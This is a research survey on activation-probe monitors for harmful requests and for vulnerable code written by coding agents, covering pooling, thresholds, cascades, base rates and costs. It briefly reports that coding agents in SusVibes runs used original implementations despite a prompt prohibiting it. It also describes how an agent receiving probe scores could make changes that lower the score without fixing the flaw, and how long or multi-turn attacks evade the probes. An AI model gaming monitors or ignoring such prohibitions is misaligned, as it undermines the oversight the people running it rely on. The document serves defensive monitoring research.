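When a probe averages over all tokens, a 100-token request gets only 0.01% of the total weight in a 900,000-token prompt, so almost none of its signal remains. Learned weights reduce this dilution but don't prevent it in long prompts. A token with 1,000 times the weight of every other token has half of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but only 0.1% in a 900,000-token prompt. Kramár and colleagues write that attention weighting over-triggers on long prompts, but in their results the attention probe raised no false alarms on them and missed 88% of the attacks.

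Taking the highest token score prevents dilution, because other tokens cannot lower it. But every extra token adds a chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. MultiMax flagged 7.8% of the long harmless prompts. A probe trained with attention weighting but tested with a maximum flagged 44%, which may be the over-triggering the researchers meant.

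The rolling-window probe averages scores over ten tokens before taking the maximum, which smooths out isolated peaks. It missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, although it was trained without any long prompts. An attention probe trained on long prompts did about as well, but its training cost 22 times as much. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), a rolling-window probe that monitored responses during generation had a recall of 0.91 and a false positive rate of 1.7%. Qwen3Guard, a text-based monitor, had higher recall but a false positive rate of 5.8%.

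The ordinary attention probe was among the best that Kramár and colleagues tried on other datasets, where training and test data came from the same distribution. If they had chosen a design based on such data, they could have picked one that misses most long attacks.

Source files are much shorter than these prompts, but long enough for dilution to matter. A token with 1,000 times the usual weight would have 17% of the total weight in a 5,000-token file and 3% in a 36,000-token agent transcript. A rolling window is better suited to a flaw that takes up a few tokens, such as a call to a weak algorithm, than to a missing check.

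REVA scores each function over its own tokens, which keeps the rest of the file from diluting the score, but false alarms still accumulate across functions. If the false positive rate were 1% per function and errors were independent, a project with 200 secure functions would have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Conversations and edits over many turns

The multi-turn attacks begin with harmless or ambiguous questions and become malicious later. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of them, three times its miss rate on short attacks. The moving-average probe missed only 5.4%, but it also flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security, so it was probably responding mainly to the topic. The training data included only 41 multi-turn examples, so adding more might help.

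*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) uses a detector based on a model's gradients, not a probe, to address the same problem. Scoring only the latest turn loses the context that an attack has built up, while scoring the whole conversation mixes the attack with harmless turns. The proposed method scores every run of *W* consecutive turns and takes the highest score.

An agent that edits code over many turns creates a similar problem. As in the earlier example, `read_picture` can become vulnerable when a new caller passes it unchecked input. If the agent adds that caller thirty steps after writing the function, a window that covers only the latest edit leaves out `read_picture`, while one that covers the whole run includes thousands of unrelated tokens.

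Taking the maximum score over a whole run has another drawback for code. If the agent writes a vulnerable function and repairs it twenty steps later, the maximum stays high even though the function is no longer vulnerable. This problem doesn't arise with harmful requests, which remain harmful after the conversation has moved on. For code, a monitor would need to rescore the current version, together with the functions that the change affects.

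Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) tested linear probes on real coding agents in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, although they studied correctness, not security. They recorded 22,714 runs by two open-weight models, with a median of 52 steps and about 36,000 tokens. The probes predicted whether the current code passed its tests with an AUC of up to 0.83. When they applied probes trained on one benchmark to the other, AUC fell by 0.04–0.09.

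The signal therefore persists in long transcripts, but part of the signal may reflect how far the run has progressed. These benchmark tasks start with failing tests, so the code before the first edit always has the same label. Agents also run tests and read the results, which puts direct evidence of correctness into the context, while vulnerabilities rarely produce such feedback.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

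Kramár and colleagues also combined the rolling-window probe with a language model in a cascade. It has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- If the probe's score is at most τ₁, the cascade clears the request.
- If the score is at least τ₂, it flags the request.
- If the score lies between them, Gemini 2.5 Flash decides.

The error was lowest when the probe passed about 8% of requests to the language model, or about 3% according to the paper's appendix. This cascade had a lower error than the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. A cascade could also beat Gemini 2.5 Flash at about one fiftieth of its cost.

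A cascade can correct the probe's mistakes only when the probe's score is in the uncertain range. If dilution pushes an attack's score below τ₁, the language model never receives the request. The second stage also has to be more accurate than the probe on the uncertain cases. For single functions, most written verdicts were close to chance, so a cascade for code would need a stronger model or one that can examine more of the project.

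### Instruction patterns and trigger words

Better pooling cannot help if the token scores depend on the wrong features. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on last-token activations from one dataset of harmful requests and one of harmless instructions. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same datasets.

The probes performed much worse on new datasets. One probe for Llama-3.1-8B caught 42% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench dataset and 29% of those in HarmBench, and it wrongly flagged 14% of a new set of harmless instructions. Some of the other probes caught almost none of the harmful requests.

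A classifier that only counts words and short word sequences was 84–100% accurate on the familiar data, usually above 95%. Wording alone can therefore separate these datasets, although this does not prove that the probes rely on the same words. To test this more directly, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o turn harmful requests into harmless ones with the same structure, such as "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of them as harmful. After GPT-4o rephrased these harmless requests to remove the typical instruction pattern, the probes classified 83–100% of them correctly.

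The probes were also sensitive to individual words. They flagged 40–80% of the safe requests in the XSTest dataset, which contain alarming words but are harmless, such as "How to kill a Python process".

When prompted directly, the same models classified 96–100% of requests correctly, so the probes failed to use information that the models had. The probes could fit their training data largely without that information, because the harmful and harmless examples came from different datasets and any difference in style predicted the label. Training on pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions avoids this problem, although a probe could still learn to recognize the typical form of a fix instead of the vulnerability.

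### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, made the test harder by using 450 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one legitimate request about the same subject. Deploying malware and analysing it after an attack, for example, involve much of the same vocabulary. Schwarz trained difference-in-means probes for five models on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 ordinary instructions, set each threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests, and then applied it unchanged. The table compares a broad test with the main set of 70 matched pairs.

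| Measure | Broad test | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.996–0.999 | 0.70–0.86 |
| Within-pair ranking | – | 83–93% |
| Harmful requests flagged | 94–98% | 94–100% |
| Harmless requests flagged | 0–1.2% | 69–99% |

As in Melo and colleagues' results on code, the probes ranked most pairs correctly but classified single items much less accurately. Even with a new threshold chosen on matched pairs, their average error on other pairs was 23–33%. Three other kinds of probe, trained on the same activations, flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20–67% of the harmful ones.

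The harmless requests in the broad test came from XSTest, on which Wang and colleagues had measured false alarm rates of 40–80%. The two studies used different layers, pooling methods and thresholds. A low false alarm rate on one set of harmless requests is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low on another set, or even for another probe on the same set.

Wording does not explain all of the probes' success. Classifiers based on word and character frequencies had an AUC of about 0.98 on the broad test but only 0.54–0.57 on the matched pairs, well below the probes' scores. When Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs, AUC on held-out pairs rose to at least 0.98, so the activations contain useful information. But a word-frequency classifier trained the same way reached 0.95, and some of the improvement may come from patterns typical of the language models that wrote the pairs.

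He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, attribute similar false alarms partly to taking the maximum token score, which can depend on a few technical terms. As in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), they average token scores over a sliding window, here of 16 tokens. They then average the eight highest window scores. During training, they also penalise uneven scores on harmless examples. At a false positive rate of 1%, the share of attacks detected was 36% higher than with earlier probes of this kind.

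Neighbouring windows overlap, so one extreme token raises the scores of 16 windows, and the eight highest-scoring windows can all come from the same part of the text. In code, a method that requires sustained evidence could also miss a flaw only a few tokens long.

Safe code often contains security vocabulary. A test for the repaired `read_picture` would include `../../../etc/passwd` to confirm that the function rejects it, and a probe that associates this string with path traversal might flag the test. Fixes often add names such as `sanitize`, so a probe trained on pairs of vulnerable and fixed code might also classify a vulnerable function as safe because it calls a badly written `sanitize_path`. Measuring both errors would require secure code with many attack strings and vulnerable code with names that suggest safety.

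### Adding an instruction to improve transfer

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, propose an improvement that takes little compute. They append a short instruction to the user's message to begin the response by classifying the input as malicious or benign, and apply the probe at the end of this instruction. The system then discards the instruction, so the model's answer to the user does not change.

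The study used 13 datasets and always tested the probe on one it had not trained on. The table gives averages over the nine datasets that contain malicious requests.

| Model | AUC: no instruction | AUC: with instruction | Caught at 1% false positives: no instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 0.94 | 31% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.92 | 0.95 | 18% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.94 | 0.95 | 30% | 35% |

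An instruction to choose between two meaningless labels, A and B, raised the AUC for Llama almost as much. But with that instruction, the probe caught only 22% of malicious requests at a 1% false positive rate, fewer than with no instruction. Asking for a classification seems to improve the ranking, while naming the real classes helps at a strict threshold.

The results partly address the concern raised by Wang and colleagues. On AdvBench, David and Fomin's probe for Llama-3.1-8B caught 78% of harmful requests without the instruction and 94% with it, compared with 42% in the earlier study. Most of this improvement came without the instruction, probably because they trained on a dozen datasets instead of two. On HarmBench, the probe caught only 24% without the instruction and 45% with it. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

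David and Fomin's experiment does not answer Schwarz's objection. Their harmless examples came mainly from ordinary chats and instructions, not from legitimate requests on dangerous topics. Their 1% false positive rate also depends on a threshold suited to the test data, whereas Schwarz's probes failed at a threshold carried over from other data. David and Fomin describe their gain as better ranking, not calibration. They did not test conversations, tool output or code, and their chat-style prompts provide no evidence about the long inputs on which Kramár and colleagues' simpler probes failed.

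The same method could be tried on code by instructing the model to classify a function as vulnerable or secure. This might help, since placing labelled examples before the function improved one model's probes in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections*. But language models recognise harmful requests almost perfectly when asked, while they often classify single functions with accuracy close to chance. They may therefore have much less knowledge about vulnerabilities for the instruction to bring out.

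## Using probe scores to monitor a coding agent

A probe score is useful to someone running a coding agent only if it leads to an action, such as stopping the agent, asking a person to read the code, or starting a slower check. How often that action is justified depends on the probe's error rates and on how much of the code is vulnerable.

### How many alarms are correct

On PrimeVul's test pairs, REVA flagged about 60% of the vulnerable functions and 40% of the secure ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 functions.

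| Vulnerable functions | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct | Share of cleared functions that are vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 10 | 393 | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 30 | 380 | 7% | 3.4% |
| 250 | 150 | 300 | 33% | 18% |
| 500 | 300 | 200 | 60% | 40% |

Researchers usually measure accuracy on balanced tests, which correspond to the last row. In the second row, the same detector raises almost 13 false alarms for every true one.

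An alarm multiplies the odds that a function is vulnerable by the ratio of the recall to the false positive rate, here 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. If 50 of 1,000 functions are vulnerable, the odds are 1 to 19 before an alarm and 1.5 to 19 after it, which is a probability of 7%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the ratio would have to be 19, so a detector with 60% recall would need a false positive rate of about 3%.

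### How often AI-written code is vulnerable

Published studies count flawed commits, snippets or tasks, so they do not directly give the share of vulnerable functions. They also label flaws differently.

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,579 GitHub commits whose metadata named an AI assistant. They ran the static analyser Semgrep on the code before and after each commit and counted the new warnings on changed lines. An older audit by Fu and colleagues, cited in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026), covered snippets that GitHub Copilot had written in public projects.

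The security company Veracode tests models on short functions that can be written securely or insecurely, then uses its own static analyser to check the code for four types of weakness. The *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives the overall result, and the *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes the method.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 features that agents must add to existing Python projects. Each task has tests for functionality and security. Wang, Zhao and colleagues later ran OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol on the benchmark in *AuraForge* (2026). *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports results from Endor Labs, another security company, for Claude Fable 5.1 on similar tasks.

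| Code | Source of labels | Share with a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Commits by AI assistants (Liu and colleagues) | Semgrep, before and after | 1.7% of commits |
| Copilot snippets (Fu and colleagues) | static analysers | 30% in Python, 24% in JavaScript |
| Short functions (Veracode) | Veracode's static analyser | 44% of tasks |
| SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet | security tests | 79% of working solutions |
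| SusVibes, GPT 5.6 Sol | security tests | 75% of working solutions |
| SusVibes tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 | security tests | 57% of working solutions |

The SusVibes rates are high partly because Zhao and colleagues chose features that human developers had once implemented insecurely. The rates measure how agents handle security-sensitive work, not how often an ordinary function is vulnerable. Most commits have little to do with security, which helps explain the 1.7%.

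The commit figure also depends on which code Semgrep flags. Of the 22,687 security warnings that Liu and colleagues counted, 8,677 concerned `path.join` or `path.resolve`, the JavaScript counterparts of the call in `read_picture`. Such a call is dangerous only if an outsider controls the path and nothing checks it. Two of the researchers inspected 99 warnings and found that 86% were real issues. But the sample covered every kind of warning, and 89% of all warnings concerned maintainability, so the 86% may not hold for security warnings. The true rate could be lower if many security warnings are false alarms, or higher because Semgrep misses flaws that match none of its patterns.

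*Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) warns against comparing numbers across these methods, because passing a security test and getting no warning from a static analyser are different definitions of "secure". In Andročec's own experiment, scanners reported 6,721 findings in 400 web applications built by Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, about 17 per application, but nobody confirmed that any of the findings was exploitable.

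The first two rows of the base-rate table probably fit everyday changes best, while the third or fourth may best fit code that handles passwords, files or outside input. An operator can therefore raise the share of correct alarms by applying a probe only to code that handles such data, provided the probe's error rates are no worse there.

### Thresholds on new projects and new models

A change in the share of vulnerable functions changes how likely an alarm is to be correct, but not the detector's recall or false positive rate. Those two rates can also change if the code itself is different. Suppose an operator sets a threshold that 5% of secure functions in one project exceed, and the scores follow a bell curve. If secure functions in the next project score half a standard deviation higher on average, the false positive rate rises to 13%, and if they score a full standard deviation higher,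 it rises to 26%. If they score half a standard deviation lower, it falls to 1.6%, but the probe misses more vulnerabilities. The probe may rank the functions within each project equally well in all these cases.

Shifts of this size are plausible. In the earlier calculation from Melo and colleagues' results, features that both versions of a function share, such as its purpose and the project's style, made scores vary by about twice the gap between the two versions.

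Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a similar problem with probes on agents that use tools. The probes used a Qwen2.5-7B agent's activations after it had received a tool result containing a planted instruction to predict whether the agent would follow it. Thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 19% and 20%. Another probe had an AUC of 0.92, but at a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction. The sample is small and the agents were not writing code, but the experiment shows that a high AUC does not guarantee useful detection at a strict threshold.

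Gao also gives the minimum number of secure examples needed to set a threshold. Suppose an operator places it at the highest score among *m* independent secure examples. The chance that more than a share *α* of future secure examples will exceed it is

(1 − *α*)^*m*.

To keep this chance below 5%, *m* must be at least 59 for a false positive rate of 5%, 299 for 1%, and 598 for the 0.5% that Ding and colleagues recommend. Functions from the same project resemble each other, so they do not count as independent examples. A threshold meant for new projects therefore needs examples from many projects.

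Limiting the total number of alarms is easier because it requires no labels. If at least 90% of a project's functions are secure and a probe flags 1% of all the functions, the false positive rate cannot be above about 1.1%. This keeps the workload predictable but leaves the recall unknown.

The limit on false alarms also has to account for the number of checks per task. Gao points out that a false alarm rate of 5% per step becomes a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent steps. If an agent writes ten functions per task and the operator wants false alarms in at most 1% of tasks, the rate per function has to be about 0.1%.

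Each new model requires a new probe, because a probe's weights apply to particular positions in the activation vector and the same position can represent something different in another model. If the new model's vectors have a different length, the old probe will not run. After a smaller update, the old probe still produces scores, but they may be wrong without any visible sign of a fault. Gao mentions this risk but does not test it, and none of the probe studies on code measures it.

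An operator who has kept the labelled functions can refit the probe for a new model with little computation, by running the model on each function once and fitting a linear probe to the activations. The operator then has to choose a new threshold and repeat the tests. Changing the prompt around the code also changes the activations, so it requires the same procedure.

### Blocking code automatically

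If 5% of 1,000 functions are vulnerable, a monitor that blocked everything REVA flags would stop 30 vulnerable functions and 380 secure ones. A stricter threshold would block fewer secure functions but catch few vulnerable ones. The hypothetical detector from the earlier calculation, with an AUC of 0.65, finds about 2% of vulnerabilities at a false positive rate of 0.5%. It would catch one of the 50 vulnerable functions and raise about five false alarms.

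Blocking also gives the agent a reason to rewrite the code and try again. If each version still had the flaw and an independent 60% chance of detection, one would get through within three attempts 78% of the time. Successive versions resemble each other, so the real figure is probably lower. But an agent that receives the score as feedback could also find harmless changes that lower it without fixing the flaw. Such changes may not be hard to find, since unrelated comments changed the scores of a text-trained detector in Bian and colleagues' experiment.

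More false alarms are acceptable when an alarm triggers a minor response than when it triggers a block. With 380 false alarms for 30 true ones, responding to every alarm is worthwhile if the benefit of responding to a true alarm is at least 13 times the harm of responding to a false one. Running extra security tests could meet this condition, but interrupting a developer often would not.

### Ranking code under a fixed review budget

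A team that can read only part of its code can use the scores to decide what to read first. Human review is a bottleneck. Haynes puts the cost of generation with Claude Fable 5.1 at about $10 per verified secure fix, but the cost of human review for the same run at about $7,800, because a reviewer has to read every patch to find out which ones are secure.

If REVA's scores for secure and vulnerable functions followed bell curves of equal width, its error rates would correspond to an AUC of about 0.64. If 50 of 1,000 functions were vulnerable, reviewers who read the 100 highest-scoring functions would then find about 10 of the 50, compared with 5 in a random selection of 100. If they read the top 200, they would find 18, compared with 10 in a random selection of 200. These estimates assume that reviewers recognise every flaw they read.

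Doubling the yield would be valuable, but ranking functions by length might do as well. On PrimeVul's full test set, length alone gave an AUC of 0.81. Long functions take longer to read, so a fair comparison with the probe would have reviewers read the same number of lines under both rankings, not the same number of functions. REVA's published test cannot show which ranking is better, because each vulnerable function in it has a secure counterpart that is usually of similar length.

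Ranking functions by probe score does not require a calibrated threshold, since the team reads only as many of the top functions as it has time for. But scores from different projects may not be comparable. If one project's style raises all its scores, its functions could take up all of the team's review time, so ranking within each project is safer.

A slower detector, rather than a person, can examine the highest-scoring functions. Lbath and Amini plan to have REVA pass only high-risk functions to an agentic detector or to a system that tries to build a working attack. Their existing results allow a rough estimate of the benefit. VulTriage, running on GLM-5.3-Flash, flagged about 64% of vulnerable functions and 46% of secure ones. The table compares two ways of spending $6.75 on 1,000 functions, 50 of them vulnerable, assuming the two detectors make independent errors.

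| Method | Functions VulTriage examines | Vulnerabilities found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulTriage on a random selection | 507 | 16 | 222 |
| VulTriage on the functions that REVA flags | 410 | 19 | 175 |

REVA improves precision only a little here because both detectors make many errors. If they tend to make the same errors, the gain is even smaller. A more accurate second stage would benefit more from having fewer functions to examine.

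### Comparing an edit with the version before it

Probes rank two versions of a function much better than they judge one function alone. When an agent edits existing code, the earlier version is available, so a monitor can compare the two. Melo and colleagues suggest applying their direction in code review to flag edits that move the activations toward the riskier side.

Suppose an agent reorganises the repaired `read_picture` and drops the path check. When the monitor subtracts the old score from the new one, the part common to both scores cancels out.

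The published 87–88% comes from tests in which one version in every pair was vulnerable. Most edits neither add nor remove a vulnerability, so the figure is not the detection rate of such a monitor. If harmless edits were equally likely to raise or lower the score, a monitor that flagged every increase would flag half of them.

A stricter threshold gives a more useful estimate. Suppose the change in score averages 1.13 for edits that introduce a flaw and 0 for harmless edits, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The table shows the result for 1,000 edits, 50 of which introduce a flaw, with the threshold set to flag 5% of the harmless ones.

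| What the monitor scores | Flaws found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version alone, AUC 0.65 | 7 | 48 | 12% |
| Change from the previous version | 15 | 48 | 24% |

Probes could perform much worse on real edits. In most training pairs the vulnerable version is shorter, but an agent that introduces a flaw while building a feature usually makes the code longer. In the closest published test, Cichoń and Dmitruk's probes did little better than chance on fixes that removed code. Conversely, deleting unused code could raise the score without adding a flaw.

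New files are another gap because they have no earlier version to compare with. The agent could write several solutions to the same request, and the monitor could compare their scores, as Bui and colleagues did for correctness. This may help choose the best one, but all of them could be vulnerable.

Flaws that span several functions are even harder to detect. A new caller can make `read_picture` vulnerable without changing its text, so a probe run on that function alone gives it the same score as before. REVA's prompt includes a function's call sites, so rescoring unchanged functions with their new callers could in principle reveal the problem. But on PrimeVul, including call sites made no statistically significant difference.

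The monitor also has to match old functions with new ones. Wiryadi paired them by file path and name, left out vulnerable functions without a match, and averaged the score gaps within the matched pairs. An agent that renames or splits a function would break this matching, and averaging could hide one dangerous change among many harmless ones. It is better to compare each edit with the last version that someone reviewed than with the previous edit, because several small increases can each stay below the threshold.

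### Who can run the monitor

A developer can apply a probe to its own coding model, while a customer of a closed model has to apply it to a separate open-weight model that reviews the code. The two setups differ in what they can detect and how much they cost.

| | Developer of the writing model | Customer with an open-weight reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | the writer's, which can reflect the request and its reasoning | the reviewer's, from the code and any added context |
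| Time of the check | before, during or after writing | after writing |
| Extra computation | the probe only | running the reviewer as well |
| New probe needed | with every new version of the coding model | when the customer changes the reviewer |
| Deliberate flaws | the decision to insert one may be detectable | only what the code reveals |

A reviewer is stable because the customer can keep the same version for years. But a new version of the coding agent may write different code, so the customer should recheck the threshold even if the probe stays the same. The reviewer will often be weaker than the model it checks, so it may miss flaws that a better model would represent clearly.

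Lbath and Amini's figure of about $1 per 1,000 functions assumes that a graphics processor rented for $3.50 an hour is always busy. At 0.93 seconds per function, the processor could screen about 93,000 functions a day. A team that produces 1,000 functions a day but keeps the processor running would pay $84 a day, or about 8 cents per function. Sharing a reviewer between teams or checking code in batches would lower the cost.

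Anthropic and Google DeepMind already defend their products against jailbreaks with cascades that begin with a probe, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of research papers. As of December 2026, no laboratory or security vendor appears to have announced a probe that checks a coding agent's output for accidental vulnerabilities. Wiryadi leaves the task of connecting a probe to a working agent for future research, as do Lbath and Amini.

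### Other checks and what they cost

The table compares REVA with other ways of checking code. The first four rows use PrimeVul's test pairs. The last uses code that agents wrote for Wang and colleagues, so its rates are not directly comparable with the others.

| Check | Vulnerable code flagged | Secure code flagged | Cost per 1,000 functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, Cppcheck or Flawfinder | accuracy of 51%, close to chance | – | very low |
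| REVA on GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 40% | $1.30 |
| VulTriage on GLM-5.3-Flash | 64% | 46% | $13.30 |
| VulAgent on GLM-5.3-Flash | 25% | 20% | $97.80 |
| Security tests written by AuraForge | 98.6% | 2.8% | not reported |

Static analysers are still useful despite their poor result on PrimeVul, which tests whether a tool can distinguish a function from its fix. Many of the flaws in that test match no simple pattern, but static analysers can find known dangerous calls with little compute. Unlike a probe's score, their warnings also give the line and the reason for each problem.

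Security tests look far better than anything else in the table. AuraForge uses a language model to write tests that attack a program and check whether the attack succeeds. Wang and colleagues ran these tests on 2,450 working solutions. Human-written tests caught 98.3% of the vulnerable solutions, almost the same share as AuraForge's tests, but wrongly rejected 16.7% of the secure ones, mostly because they required some detail of the original fix.

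These tests had a large advantage, though, because AuraForge was given the vulnerability to look for and kept only tests that failed on the vulnerable code and passed on the known fix. A monitor of new code has no known vulnerability or fix to work from. The human-written and AuraForge tests agreed on 93% of the solutions, and the researchers took those shared results as correct, so code with a flaw that both had missed also counted as secure. For the rest, they ran an attack and checked the outcome by hand.

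Proofs give the strongest guarantee. A machine-checked proof can establish, for example, that no input will make a program crash with a memory error, while tests cover only some inputs. Language models can speed up the writing of verified code, but verification is still so expensive that few developers use it in production. A proof also covers only the stated property, so a proof that `read_picture` never crashes would not rule out path traversal.

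Adding security requirements to a specification can also reduce the number of flaws a check has to find. Andročec gave Claude Code and Codex 100 specifications, with and without a paragraph of security requirements. The paragraph reduced scanner findings per application by about a third. It also roughly doubled the number of external packages the applications declared, and known flaws in those packages partly offset the gain. Median generation time rose from 180 to 350 seconds with Claude Code, and from 129 to 168 seconds with Codex.

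Naming the expected weaknesses may help more. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 produced working, secure solutions to 61% of BaxBench's web backend tasks, and to 82% when the prompt named the relevant risks. The sample was small, and in practice a developer would have to know the risks in advance.

### What to test before relying on a probe

None of the published evaluations covers all the conditions a monitor would meet. A team considering a probe should ask for a test that meets the following requirements:

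1. Labels come from running the code. Each vulnerable example should fail an actual attack, and the attack tests should accept several different secure solutions, so that they do not simply demand the original fix.
2. The test set contains no copies or near copies of the training data. Both versions of a function, all variants of a prompt and all code from a project should stay on the same side of the split.
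3. The test code is newer than the training data of the model whose activations the probe reads. The agent also must not be able to look up the answer. In 16% of 5,174 SusVibes runs, Wang and colleagues found that agents had located and used the original implementation, although the prompt prohibited it. Endor Labs' *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* describes a related precaution, in which the company leaves tasks out of the score if agents may have memorised the fix.
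4. Fixes remove code about as often as they add it. The test should also include harmless edits of both kinds, and edits that add a useless check but leave the flaw in place.
5. The probe competes with simple alternatives, including function length, word frequencies, new warnings from a static analyser and the reviewer's own verdict. For ranking, each method should get the same number of lines to review.
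6. The code comes from the agent that the probe will monitor, with a realistic share of vulnerable functions. The team should fix the threshold beforehand on other projects and report recall and false alarms per task as well as per function.

The test also has to be large enough. With 1,000 independent secure functions, a false positive rate of 1% has a margin of error of about 0.6 points. With 100 vulnerable functions, a recall of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. If 5% of an agent's functions are vulnerable, evaluators have to check about 2,000 functions to find 100 vulnerable ones, which makes labelling the most expensive part of the evaluation.

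An easier first step is to record scores without acting on them and compare them with flaws that reviewers, tests or attackers find later. This shows how the scores vary between projects and how many alarms a given threshold would raise. It cannot measure recall reliably, because code with undiscovered flaws is counted as secure.
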